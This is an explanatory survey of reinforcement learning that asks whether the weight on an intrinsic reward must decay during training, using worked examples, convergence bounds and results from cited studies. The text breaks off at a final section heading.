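# Must the Weight on an Intrinsic Reward Decay During Training? Convergence and Open-Ended Learning in Embodied Agents

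## Extrinsic reward, intrinsic reward and the weight between them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that increase a numerical score, called the reward. Many agents train on two rewards at once. The extrinsic reward defines the task the designer wants done. The intrinsic reward comes from the agent's own experience or internal state, such as reaching an unfamiliar place or recharging a low battery. The designer multiplies the intrinsic reward by a weight, which many papers write as β, before adding it to the extrinsic reward. The question is whether β has to shrink to zero during training and, if it does, how that affects an agent that will keep operating for a long time.

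### States, actions and return

A wheeled robot carries parcels around an office building. Its state at each time step consists of its position, whether it holds a parcel, and its battery charge. It then takes an action, such as moving a metre in one of four directions or putting the parcel down. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and learning means changing that rule. After each action the robot receives a reward, which here is 1 when a parcel reaches the right desk and 0 otherwise.

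A parcel that arrives soon is better than one that arrives late, so later rewards count for less. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a delivery 100 steps away is worth 0.37 and one 200 steps away is worth 0.13. The return is the sum of all the discounted rewards. The optimal policy has the highest expected return, meaning the average over the randomness in the building and in the robot's choices.

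A robot like this is an embodied agent, meaning that it acts through a physical or simulated body whose condition affects what it can do. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, warns against equating the whole robot with the agent in reinforcement learning theory. That agent is only the component that learns from reward. The battery, the motors and the mechanism that computes the reward are part of the agent's environment, even though they are inside the robot. The theory therefore allows rewards that depend on a battery gauge or on the robot's own memory.

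The delivery reward is easy to state but hard to learn from, because every policy scores zero until the first parcel arrives and the robot cannot tell a better policy from a worse one. If only one sequence of 20 moves led to the desk, and the robot chose each move at random from four, it would find that sequence about once in a trillion tries. Engineers call such rewards sparse. The classical remedy is to mix some random actions into the policy, but Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) point out in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* that this treats all untried actions alike and becomes less effective as the range of possible observations grows. An intrinsic reward gives the robot something to learn from before the first delivery. If every new corridor earns a small reward, the robot covers the building and eventually reaches the desk.

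*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) reports experiments on small grid-world puzzles, including one in which the agent has to unlock a door and pick up an object behind it. On that puzzle, agents with only the task reward, or with the task reward and a simple novelty bonus, averaged at most 0.6 percent success over the first million steps of training. With an intrinsic reward selected by an automated search, the average over two million steps was 37 percent, though only 3 of 10 runs ended with the puzzle reliably solved. Intrinsic reward can therefore make a large difference on a sparse task, but the choice of intrinsic reward matters.

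### The mixed objective

An agent that trains on both rewards maximises the mixed objective:

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ (eₜ + β iₜ) ]

Here π is the policy, eₜ and iₜ are the extrinsic and intrinsic rewards at step t, and E is the expected value. When β = 0, the objective includes only the extrinsic reward.

β works as an exchange rate between the two rewards. Suppose the robot stands 10 steps from the desk with a parcel, and a detour through an unvisited storeroom would add 20 steps and bring intrinsic rewards with a discounted sum of 2. Going straight to the desk is worth 0.99¹⁰, or 0.90. Delivering after the detour is worth 0.99³⁰, or 0.74. The detour therefore costs 0.16 in extrinsic return and earns 2β, and it pays whenever β is above about 0.08. At β = 0.01 the robot goes straight to the desk. At β = 0.1 it looks into the storeroom first.

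The weight β means little apart from the intrinsic reward it multiplies. Metoyer gave the searched reward a weight of 1.0 and the novelty bonus a weight of 0.001 in the same set of experiments. *An Evaluation Study of Intrinsic Motivation Techniques applied to Reinforcement Learning* (2022) advises against adding the raw reward signals together because their scales can differ so much. According to Nguyen and Nguyen, most designers choose β by hand for each task and fix it before training.

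Notation for the weight varies between papers. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the total reward as λ times the intrinsic reward plus (1 − λ) times the extrinsic reward, with λ between 0 and 1. For any λ below 1, dividing this total by 1 − λ leaves the best policy unchanged and gives the extrinsic reward plus β times the intrinsic reward, where β = λ/(1 − λ), so a λ of one half corresponds to β = 1. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a third letter with a time index, which allows the weight to fall during training.

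The intrinsic part of the total reward, β iₜ, can shrink in two ways that are easy to confuse. The designer can lower β, or iₜ can shrink while β stays fixed, as happens with many curiosity rewards once the agent has seen the same places often enough. An argument that the weight must decay is about β, and how much it matters depends a good deal on how iₜ changes on its own.

### The main kinds of intrinsic reward

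The simplest intrinsic reward is based on visit counts, commonly iₜ = 1/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of times the agent has been in state s. The reward is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. Two camera images are almost never identical, so an exact count is useless to a robot that navigates by sight. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a substitute, the pseudo-count. A predictor estimates how probable an observation is, and an effective number of earlier sightings is calculated from how much that estimate changes after one more sighting.

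When prediction error is the intrinsic reward, the agent trains a model f that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The reward is the distance between the predicted and actual next states, iₜ = ‖f(sₜ, aₜ) − sₜ₊₁‖, so a robot gets little reward in a corridor it knows well. Caron and colleagues note that this scheme is weak where outcomes are random, because the error never goes away and a lamp that flickers unpredictably keeps producing reward.

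Random network distillation also uses an error, but the agent does not predict future observations. One neural network, with parameters set at random and then frozen, turns each observation into a list of numbers. A second network trains to reproduce those numbers, and its error on the current observation is the reward. The more often the robot has seen a place, the smaller the error there. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) groups this method with the curiosity rewards, since the error measures what a model has yet to learn.

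Information gain rewards the agent for learning how its environment works. The agent holds probabilistic beliefs about the environment's rules, and its reward is the drop in uncertainty after a new observation: iₜ = H(beliefs before) − H(beliefs after), where H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. A single observation can increase the agent's uncertainty, so some versions use the expected drop, or measure how far the beliefs moved. Once the robot has learned how often the lamp flickers, it gets no more reward for watching it because it has nothing more to learn from it.

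Empowerment measures how much control an agent has over its next state. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) defines it as the maximum, over ways of choosing actions, of I(A; S′ | s), the mutual information between the action A and the next state S′ given the current state s. This is the most information the agent could send into the world through its actions. A robot in the middle of a hall that can move in four directions, each with a distinct result, has an empowerment of 2 bits. In a dead end, three of those moves hit a wall and leave the robot where it is, so only two results are possible and its empowerment is 1 bit. The reward therefore draws the robot towards places where its actions can lead to more distinct results.

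The last kind rewards the relief of a bodily need. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this reward, which has its origin in physiology. Each internal variable has a set point, the level at which the body does best. A function D measures how far the body is from that point, and the reward is the fall in D from one step to the next, iₜ = D(hₜ) − D(hₜ₊₁), where h is the internal state. For example, let h be a robot's missing charge, from 0 for a full battery to 1 for an empty one, and let D = h². Charging from h = 0.8 to 0.3 gives a reward of 0.64 − 0.09 = 0.55, while charging from 0.3 to 0 gives only 0.09. As the robot drives off, h grows again and the reward is slightly negative at each step.

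### Exploration bonuses and drives

These rewards all count as intrinsic, but designers use them for two quite different purposes, which the history of the term helps to explain. In the mid-twentieth century, the psychologist Clark Hull held that all behaviour stems from bodily needs such as hunger and thirst, and that reducing a need reinforces the behaviour that led to it. Some animals' behaviour did not fit this theory. In 1950, Harry Harlow reported that rhesus monkeys would work at mechanical puzzles for hours without food or any other reward, and he coined the term "intrinsic motivation" to describe this. When the monkeys were rewarded for the puzzles, they explored them less spontaneously, according to *The Emerging Neuroscience of Intrinsic Motivation*. The idea is older than the term. *On what motivates us* traces it to Robert Woodworth, who wrote early in the century of activities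 that run on their own "native drive". It also describes hungry rats that endured electric shocks to explore a new place.

Robert White argued in 1959, as Barto recounts, that adding curiosity to the list of bodily drives would stretch the concept of a drive beyond recognition, because no bodily deficit causes exploration and no act comparable to eating ends it. Psychologists therefore used "intrinsic motivation" to mean motivation that bodily drives could not explain. Engineers built curiosity rewards, but they also applied Hull's idea of bodily drives to robots that monitor fuel, power or temperature and earn reward when a deficit shrinks. Both kinds of reward are intrinsic if "intrinsic" means that the agent computes the reward from its own experience or internal state.

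An exploration bonus is an intrinsic reward that the designer adds only to help the agent find extrinsic reward. The parcel robot gets a bonus for entering new corridors because one of them leads to the desk, and the bonus is no longer useful once the robot knows the building. A drive is an intrinsic reward tied to an internal variable, such as battery charge, that the agent must keep within bounds. It remains useful for as long as the robot operates, because the battery keeps running down.

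Baldassarre (2019), in *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*, describes the same contrast as a difference in "time signature". Motivations that serve the body go away when the agent has what it needs and return when supplies run low. Motivations that serve knowledge tend to go away for good once the agent has learned something, unless it forgets. Lowering β to zero therefore removes a learning aid if the weighted reward serves knowledge, but removes the incentive for a recurring task if that reward serves the body.

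Researchers in this literature use the same terms differently. Baldassarre classes hunger as an extrinsic motivation because it serves the acquisition of material resources, but by the definition used here it is a drive and therefore intrinsic. *The Barbados 2018 List of Open Issues in Continual Learning* (2018) uses "drives" for any motivation that brings an agent useful experience, including curiosity. Barto doubts that extrinsic and intrinsic reward can be cleanly separated and prefers to speak of a continuum. The distinction is easier to draw for an engineered agent than for an animal, since someone decided what the agent's task was.

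The formula for an intrinsic reward also doesn't always show its role. Metoyer's searched reward has the mathematical form of a drive, with needs that events relieve and that may grow back. But the needs are for new views, picking things up, dropping them and opening doors, and in the version that the search selected, only the need for new views grows back within an attempt. The reward is there to help the agent solve puzzles, so it functions as an exploration bonus. Empowerment, which rewards control, can instead function as a drive. Belikov describes an agent whose motors become unreliable when its energy is low. Because low energy reduces its control, the agent has an incentive to visit charging stations even though it gets no reward for charge itself.

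### The claim and the worry

Both *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022) and Caron and colleagues raise the possibility that an agent which maximises the mixed objective with a constant β will settle on a policy that is not the best one for the task. The claim is that the designer must therefore reduce β to zero during training, so that the final policy is optimised for the extrinsic reward alone.

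Once an intrinsic reward has decayed to zero, it gives the agent no added incentive to explore, as *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) observes. This is a worry for an agent with a long life in a changing world. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) warns that old knowledge needs regular checking wherever the environment changes. If β also multiplies a drive, the agent loses its reward for keeping its body in working order, which *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) treats as the fundamental motivation of an embodied agent.

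## The argument that a constant weight prevents convergence

The argument for lowering β to zero has four premises:

1. Only extrinsic return counts as success.
2. Training brings the agent to the best policy for whatever reward it trains on.
3. The intrinsic reward does not fade with experience.
4. In some states the intrinsic reward favours a different action from the one that is best for the task.

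An agent with a constant β trains on the mixed objective to the end. If training finds the best policy for that objective, and the intrinsic reward still favours different actions from the task, the final policy can earn less extrinsic return than the best one available. Once β reaches zero, the mixed objective is the same as the task objective, and training leads to the best policy for the task. These premises show only that a constant β can reduce extrinsic return, which it does only if it is large enough to change what the agent chooses.

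*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* makes this argument and proposes a remedy, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization, which adjusts the balance between the two rewards during training. Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, likewise hold that the learned policy stays biased as long as the exploration bonus is above zero. The argument does not apply to some intrinsic rewards, because they fade by themselves. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a way to adjust an added reward so that it does not change which actions are best for the task.

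### An early case in simulated robots

Zahedi, Martius and Ay (2013), in *Linear combination of one-step predictive information with an external reward*, came to the argument against their own expectations. They wanted robots capable of open-ended learning, and they kept the weight constant because a decaying weight would slowly switch off the robot's internal motivation. Their intrinsic reward was predictive information, the mutual information between one sensor reading and the next:

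I(Sₜ₊₁; Sₜ) = H(Sₜ₊₁) − H(Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ)

The reward is high when the readings vary widely but each one is predictable from the one before. A robot can keep earning it indefinitely, so the premise that the intrinsic reward does not fade holds here.

The strongest effect appeared in a simulated six-legged robot that had to climb out of a walled arena. It earned extrinsic reward only for the distance it got beyond the walls. With walls 0.2 metres high, robots without intrinsic reward needed about 5,000 updates on average to learn to escape. Robots whose intrinsic reward was at most 1 percent of the largest extrinsic reward needed about 1,000. But at every wall height, the final performance of the robots with intrinsic reward was equal to or lower than that of robots without it.

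Two further experiments give the argument less support. The intrinsic reward made no visible difference when a six-legged robot had to walk as far as possible on a flat floor, with a reward that rose smoothly with distance. The second task was to swing up a pole on a moving cart and balance it. Balancing keeps the sensor readings almost constant, so rewarding predictive information conflicts with the task. Even so, with weights below 5 percent, the final performance was almost the same as with no intrinsic reward. Rewarding only the entropy of the readings also conflicts with balancing, but every constant weight that Zahedi and colleagues tried for this reward improved both learning speed and final performance.

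Zahedi and colleagues concluded that researchers should pursue a decaying weight, though they did not test one. They also drew an analogy with the learning rate, the size of the correction that a learner makes after new experience, which must decay for learning to converge. The analogy is weak because a shrinking learning rate averages out noise and lets the learner converge whatever its objective is, whereas the weight β helps to define the objective. An agent with a constant β and a decaying learning rate can still converge, though possibly to a policy that is not the best one for the task.

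### Three meanings of "failure to converge"

An agent that settles on the wrong policy has still converged in the mathematical sense, so the complaint is about which policy it reached. Lowering β directly addresses this, because at β = 0 the best policy for the mixed objective is also the best policy for the task.

An agent can also fail to converge because a novelty bonus changes with every visit, so the agent trains on a changing reward that a fixed policy may be unable to maximise. Whitney and colleagues describe an agent that updates its policy only between episodes. It identifies the most novel state, goes there and stays for the rest of the episode, even though the novelty wears off while it is there. Many agents also learn from a replay buffer, a store of past experience that keeps each bonus at the value it had when the agent earned it, so they train partly on outdated bonuses. Lowering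 β makes these changes smaller, but it also keeps changing the reward until β reaches zero.

Slow convergence is a different problem that can arise even if the agent is certain to find the best task policy eventually. Whitney and colleagues gave learners 20 episodes of data from a skilled policy in a 40-by-40 grid with one goal. A learner with only the task reward quickly converged to the best policy, while one with a novelty bonus kept exploring.

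Making the bonus fade faster is risky, because the theory that Whitney and colleagues cite guarantees convergence to the best policy only if the bonus is larger than researchers usually choose and fades more slowly than 1/N(s), where N(s) is again the visit count. The common bonus of 1/√N(s) fades slowly enough, but a state needs 10,000 visits before its bonus falls to 0.01.

*Go Beyond Imagination* (2023) reports that decaying the intrinsic reward too fast or too slowly could hinder training on a grid puzzle with twelve rooms. With a decay rate of 10⁻⁶, the intrinsic reward became very small before the agent found any goal, and the agent sometimes struggled to learn anything useful. At half that rate, the intrinsic reward was still large late in training, so the agent concentrated less on the extrinsic reward and its policy could take longer to converge.

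### How much a constant weight can cost

Suppose that the agent does reach the best policy for the mixed objective, and that its intrinsic reward lies between 0 and R at every step. Let E(π) be the expected extrinsic return of a policy π and I(π) its expected intrinsic return, both discounted. Let π₀ be the best policy for the task and πᵦ the best policy for the mixed objective. On the mixed objective πᵦ is at least as good as π₀:

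E(πᵦ) + β I(πᵦ) ≥ E(π₀) + β I(π₀)

Rearranging gives a limit on the extrinsic return that the agent loses:

E(π₀) − E(πᵦ) ≤ β [ I(πᵦ) − I(π₀) ]

Each I is a discounted sum of rewards between 0 and R, so it lies between 0 and R(1 + γ + γ² + …), which equals R/(1 − γ). The loss is therefore at most βR/(1 − γ).

Wu, Kang and Yin (2026), in *IncentRL*, prove the same bound for a penalty instead of a bonus. The agent receives the penalty when the outcomes of its actions differ from those a designer prefers. They also show that if training is imperfect and the agent's policy falls short of the best mixed return by ε, the loss is at most βR/(1 − γ) + ε.

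The bound shrinks in proportion to β, but it is loose for an agent that values the distant future. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, it equals 100β. At β = 0.01 that is 1, the parcel robot's reward for an immediate delivery, so the bound does not rule out a robot that never delivers. The preceding inequality is often more informative because it depends only on how much more intrinsic return πᵦ collects than π₀. If wandering and delivering earn nearly the same intrinsic return, the loss is small even when β is high.

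### When a small constant weight costs nothing

An agent chooses between two rooms and stays in the one it picks. Room A gives an extrinsic reward of 1 per step. Room B gives an extrinsic reward of 0.8 per step, plus an intrinsic reward of 0.5 that never fades and has weight β. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 per step is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so room A is worth 10 and room B is worth 8 + 5β. The agent picks the wrong room only if β is above 0.4.

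At β = 0.3, room B is worth 9.5 and the agent chooses room A, as it would with no intrinsic reward. At β = 1, room B is worth 13, and by choosing it the agent gives up 2 units of extrinsic return. Lowering β to 0.39 corrects this mistake as fully as lowering it to zero. So β does not have to decay to zero in this example, even though the intrinsic reward never fades and always favours the wrong room.

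The same reasoning applies to any problem with finitely many states and actions and a fixed intrinsic reward. Such a problem has finitely many policies that pick one fixed action in each state, and at least one of them is best for the mixed objective. Let δ be the difference between the highest and second-highest distinct extrinsic returns among these policies. If βR/(1 − γ) is less than δ, the agent's loss is also less than δ. None of these policies has a loss strictly between zero and δ, so the agent loses no extrinsic return. In the two-room example, δ is 2 and βR/(1 − γ) is 5β, which again gives a threshold of 0.4.

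Wu and colleagues prove a version based on single actions. For each state, they compare the best action for the task with the next best, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards, and call the smallest difference Δ. If βR/(1 − γ) is below Δ, the best policy for the task is also best for the mixed objective.

In one of their examples, this condition gives the exact threshold. An agent chooses once between an action with a reward of 1 and a penalty of log 4 (about 1.39) and an action with neither. It gives up the reward when β exceeds 1/1.39, or about 0.72.

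The condition can also be much stricter than necessary. If the agent in the two-room example could change rooms freely at every step, one step in room B would lower its extrinsic return by 0.2, so Δ would be 0.2. The condition would then require β to be below 0.04, although the agent would still choose correctly for β up to 0.4.

Wu and colleagues assume that every state has a single best action. When two actions are equally good for the task, even a tiny β can determine which one the agent takes, but this does not reduce the extrinsic return.

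In realistic tasks the guaranteed threshold can be very low. If the parcel robot can reach the desk in 10 steps or 11, the deliveries are worth 0.904 and 0.895, so the gap is at most 0.009. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, the guarantee covers only values of β below about 0.00009. A designer usually doesn't know the gap in advance. If the robot can choose its speed from a continuous range, there may be no gap, because some policies are worse than the best by arbitrarily small amounts. The loss bound still holds, but even a small β may reduce task performance slightly.

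Some agents have nonetheless done well with a constant weight. Wu and colleagues trained agents on a grid puzzle that requires fetching a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal. With a constant weight of 0.01 on the penalty, the mean success rate after two million steps was 98 percent, compared with 90.5 percent without the penalty. Each setting had only three runs. The penalty also increased with distance from the goal, so it gave the agent information about the task that a curiosity reward would not.

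*Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a test of a language-model agent on a simulated chemistry task that involved mixing paints. Halving the weight on the agent's intrinsic reward made learning slower but smoother, and doubling it made learning slightly unstable. Final performance was similar at all three weights, while an agent with no intrinsic reward levelled off lower. This pattern is expected if all three weights are below the threshold, but an intrinsic reward that faded during training could also produce it.

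### Constant and decaying bonuses in Optimistic Policy Regularization

Pham, Vaze and Chin (2026) compared constant and decaying weights on the same bonus in *Optimistic Policy Regularization*. Their agent stores its highest-scoring episodes and counts how often each action occurs in them. An action earns a positive bonus if it is more common in those episodes than in the agent's recent behaviour, and a negative one if it is less common. The bonus is intrinsic because the agent computes it from its own experience, but it encourages the agent to repeat past successes rather than seek novelty. In the standard version, the weight falls linearly to zero over training.

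The bonus lies between −2βm and 2βm, where m is the average size of the task reward. Its range is therefore 4βm, so a constant weight can reduce the task return by at most 4βm/(1 − γ), in line with the bound above.

Decay made little difference on Atari video games. Pham and colleagues scored each game on a scale where random play is 0 percent and a human player is 100 percent. The median over ten games was 156.6 percent with decay and 154.9 percent without. These figures come from one training run per game, and repeating the decaying version with two other random seeds gave medians of 109.1 and 174.1 percent, so the difference is well within the variation between seeds. The agent scored higher with decay in some games, such as *Frostbite* (24,926 with decay, 9,433 without), and lower in others, such as *Seaquest* (1,696 with decay, 4,190 without). Another version replaced the action counts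 with a neural network that imitated the best episodes. Its median, averaged over three seeds, was 63.1 percent with decay and 68.4 percent without.

The starting weight may matter more. In runs that all used decay, starting weights of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 gave medians between 153 and 157 percent, close to the 152.6 percent of an agent with no bonus. A starting weight of 2 gave 99.5 percent, which Pham and colleagues attribute to the bonus overwhelming the task reward. That weight also fell to zero, but only at the end of the run, so the agent had no time to train on the task reward alone. The result again comes from a single seed.

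Decay had a large effect when the bonus was strong and misleading. Pham and colleagues built 120 small decision problems, reversed the bonus so that it favoured the wrong actions, and set β to 2. Agents that learned from the task reward alone reached a progress score of 0.995, while agents with the constant bonus ended at −0.80. When the weight decayed to zero over 40 updates, the agents recovered to 0.99. These problems satisfy the argument's premises almost by construction, since the bonus persists, opposes the task and has a high weight. The researchers also calculated the updates exactly instead of estimating them from samples.

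A simulation in which an agent defends a computer network against an attacker gave a weaker result in the same direction. Scores closer to zero are better. Over episodes of 100 steps, the average score was −15.31 without a bonus, −15.26 with a decaying bonus that started at β = 0.5, and −15.66 with a constant bonus at the same weight. The best score, −14.80, came from a decaying bonus that started at 0.1. Lowering the starting weight from 0.5 to 0.1 improved the score by about as much as decay did.

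### Why removing the bonus does not guarantee convergence

When β reaches zero, the agent has the right objective, but it will find the best policy for that objective only if training works as well as the argument assumes. Wu and colleagues point out that their results concern which policies are optimal, not how learning proceeds.

Suppose β reaches zero before the parcel robot has made its first delivery. Every policy it tries then scores zero. Many agents learn by following the policy gradient, which is an estimate of how small changes to the policy would affect the return. *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) proves that this gradient approaches zero as rewards become sparser. The robot's policy would therefore almost stop changing, which would look like convergence even if the robot had never delivered a parcel.

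Pham and colleagues prove that the bonus no longer affects the reward once its weight is zero, but they stress that decay does not undo the updates the agent has already made. An agent that learned poor habits under the bonus keeps them when the bonus ends, and those habits determine what experience it collects next. In the 120 decision problems with the reversed bonus, agents whose weight decayed over 100 updates instead of 40 reached only 0.93.

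A formal proof of convergence needs more than a vanishing intrinsic reward. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) gives such a proof for an agent that learns to predict the cost of unsafe behaviour using an added intrinsic cost. One step of the proof requires the weighted intrinsic cost to go to zero with probability 1. The proof also adopts the assumptions of earlier proofs for Q-learning, which estimates the long-term value of each action in each state. Those proofs assume that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and that it keeps a separate estimate for each state-action pair. A robot violates the first assumption if it stops exploring when its bonus ends, and the second if it uses a neural network to make the estimates.

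Training can also miss the optimal policy when β is constant. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) studies agents that satisfy their internal needs but leave the task unsolved. It reports a calculation, made after the experiments, of the best behaviour under a constant weight of 1. On 200 puzzle layouts, no policy that kept collecting intrinsic reward without solving the puzzle beat the best solution. The mixed objective therefore favoured solving the puzzle, and an agent that abandoned it had failed to maximise even the reward it was trained on. A low task score under a constant β does not by itself show that the weight has changed which policy is best.

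## Intrinsic rewards that need no decaying weight

A constant β can be harmless if the intrinsic reward shrinks to zero as the agent learns, or if it persists but adds up to nearly the same total whatever the agent does. In the second case, the reward has little or no effect on which policy is best. The argument for decay covers neither case, because it assumes that the intrinsic reward does not fade with experience and that, in some states, it favours a different action from the task reward.

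### Bonuses that fade by themselves

The conflict with the task ends once β iₜ is small enough, even if β itself never changes.

In the two-room example, room A gives an extrinsic reward of 1 per step, and room B gives 0.8 plus an intrinsic reward of 0.5 that never fades. With β = 1, the agent always prefers room B. Now suppose the agent can change rooms at any step, and its intrinsic reward for the nth step it spends in room B is 0.5/√n. The first step in room B then gives a total reward of 1.3, and the sixth gives 1.004. The seventh would give only 0.989, less than the 1 available in room A, so the agent leaves for good after six steps, although β is still 1. Over those six steps, it earns 1.2 less extrinsic reward, before discounting, than it would have earned in room A.

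A higher β makes the detour longer but not permanent. The weighted bonus drops below 0.2 once n exceeds 6.25β², so doubling β roughly quadruples the number of visits. At β = 10 the agent spends about 625 steps in room B, so a 500-step training run would end before it left. A fading bonus removes the need to decay the weight in the long run, but the designer still has to choose a sensible weight.

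The form 1/√n comes from statistics, where the error in an average of n noisy measurements shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A bonus of this size therefore roughly matches how wrong the agent's estimate of an action's value could still be. An agent that adds the bonus to its estimate treats each action as if it were as good as it plausibly could be. If the action turns out worse than that, the agent has learned about its value, and the bonus is smaller next time. Caron and colleagues note that earlier algorithms used such bonuses to guarantee performance in problems where the agent can count its visits to each state.

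### Information gain

An information-gain reward can fade even when a robot's sensor readings are continuous and it can't count visits. Caron and colleagues study an agent whose next state is f(s, a) plus Gaussian noise. The agent doesn't know f or the size of the noise, so it starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possibilities. They prove that the information gain from one more observation converges in probability to zero as observations accumulate. This happens because the agent's beliefs concentrate around the truth, so another observation hardly changes them.

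The effect is easy to calculate for an agent that estimates a single number from readings with Gaussian noise of known size. If the agent starts with a flat prior, the variance of its posterior after n readings is proportional to 1/n, and the next reading lowers the entropy by ½ ln((n + 1)/n), or roughly 1/(2n). After 50 readings, the reward for one more is about 0.01.

The general proof makes several assumptions:

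- The prior gives some probability to models arbitrarily close to the true one.
- Statistical tests can tell the true model from the others, with an error probability that falls exponentially as data accumulate.
- The noise is additive and Gaussian, and f stays the same throughout.

Under these conditions, the value of a policy on the mixed objective converges to its value on the task reward alone, even if β is constant. This contradicts the argument for decay, at least for an agent that keeps collecting data in a fixed environment.

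However, convergence can be very slow. For one class of smooth functions and a matching prior, Caron and colleagues derive a rate of n^(−1/(2 + d/α)), where d is the number of state and action variables and α measures how smooth f is. With d = 2 and α = 2, the rate is n^(−1/3), so halving it takes 8 times as much data. With d = 20 and the same α, the rate is n^(−1/12), and halving it takes 4,096 times as much. An agent that seeks out informative data may do better than this, but a robot with many sensors and motors could still receive a noticeable bonus for its whole working life, and its designer might have to lower β anyway.

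The proof also does not show what happens in places the agent never visits. If the parcel robot has never entered the storeroom, it remains uncertain about the storeroom, so its bonus there has not faded. With a large enough β, the weighted bonus draws the robot in and then fades. The danger here is a β that is too low, because the robot then stays outside even if the storeroom contains a shortcut.

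Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *SOMBRL*, calculated how high the weight has to be. Their agent learns a model of its environment, and its intrinsic reward is the model's uncertainty about each state and action. They measure performance by regret, the total extrinsic return the agent loses over N episodes compared with the best policy. If the weight is of order √Γ_N, where Γ_N measures how much N episodes can reveal about the environment, then with high probability the regret is at most a constant times Γ_N^(3/2) √N.

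In the simplest case, with linear dynamics, Γ_N grows as log N. Ignoring constants, the average loss per episode is then (log N)^(3/2)/√N, which is 0.99 for 100 episodes, 0.28 for 10,000 and 0.05 for a million. The weight does not decay. In theory, it should even be slightly higher when the agent will run for more episodes, because Γ_N is larger.

Sukhija and colleagues assume continuous dynamics, bounded rewards and an environment that can be represented by a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model of unknown functions. Their results also cover an agent that runs without resets, if it updates its policy only after it has encountered enough uncertainty since the last update. The guarantee applies to the average loss, so occasional bad episodes are possible even late in training.

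In practice they tuned the weight instead of using the theoretical one, in most experiments with an automatic method. They also tested the approach on a radio-controlled car that had to drift into a parking space, with a sparse reward. The car learned the manoeuvre in 20 real-world episodes. Without the intrinsic reward, the same learning method succeeded in only one of five attempts, and in the other four the car learned to stay where it was.

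*Sample-efficient and Scalable Exploration in Continuous-Time RL* (2025) describes a similar method and tracks the uncertainty the agent encounters while learning to balance a pole on a cart. With an automatically tuned weight, this uncertainty fell over training but stayed higher than for two agents that planned without the intrinsic reward. The higher uncertainty is expected if the reward steers the agent towards what it has not yet learned.

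### The noisy-television problem

Prediction error persists where outcomes are random, as with the flickering lamp. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem, after a television that shows a new random image at every step.

Caron and colleagues compared expected information gain with prediction error and the entropy of the predictions in a simulated car that has to swing back and forth in a valley to gather enough speed to climb out. They added random noise to the car's movements, and in one version made the noise stronger at high speeds and near the valley floor. As a randomly acting agent collected data, the expected information gain fell towards zero in both versions. Prediction error and entropy levelled off well above zero.

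The agent estimated information gain by training several models and measuring how much their predictions disagreed. In a noisy area with plenty of data, all the models learn to predict the same spread of outcomes, so the reward is low. When the agent planned ahead with this reward, it solved the task in 18 of 20 runs with uneven noise and 17 of 20 with even noise. When the reward was the entropy of the predictions, it solved the task in 8 and 10 runs, respectively.

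Agents can sometimes learn a task despite distracting randomness. Metoyer recounts an experiment in which Yuri Burda and colleagues gave curious agents a television whose channel they could change. Learning slowed drastically, but some agents still learned to earn the extrinsic reward. A version of this problem occurs naturally in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where agents trained with random network distillation tend to seek out danger. Researchers named this habit "dancing with skulls".

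*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) reports a more controlled test in a maze of four rooms. In one room, the agent's observation included an extra number between 0 and 11 that changed at random at every step. Agents with random network distillation spent roughly two to four times as much of each episode in that room as agents trained with SGCRL, a goal-directed method. But the success rate fell by about 11 percent for the first group and 8 percent for the second, so attraction to the noise seems to explain only a small part of the drop. The noise also had a limited range, so all the observations would eventually become familiar, unlike those from a television with endless new images.

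One remedy is to reward learning progress, the improvement in the agent's predictions, instead of prediction error. Random images and familiar corridors then earn nothing, because the agent cannot get better at predicting them. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes a reward of this kind, inspired by evidence that people monitor their own learning progress when they explore. It still describes robust exploration around noisy televisions as an open problem, despite the theory for information gain. That theory's guarantee is for a Bayesian learner, which neural networks only approximate, so it does not automatically carry over to them.

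### Other rewards that last

Many novelty bonuses reset at the start of each episode, so a place the agent has visited thousands of times counts as new again. If the count in the two-room example resets this way, the agent with β = 1 spends six steps in room B in every episode and gives up 1.2 units of extrinsic reward each time, no matter how long it trains. Before discounting, that is 1.2 percent of the best total in a 100-step episode and 12 percent in a 10-step episode.

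Empowerment doesn't fade either, because it measures what the agent can do in a place, regardless of how well the agent knows it. The middle of the hall still gives the parcel robot 2 bits after a thousand visits. Learning makes the robot's estimate of its empowerment more accurate, but not smaller.

A bodily need keeps coming back. With D = h², the robot earns the same 0.55 every time it charges from h = 0.8 to h = 0.3.

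### Constant rewards in Crafter

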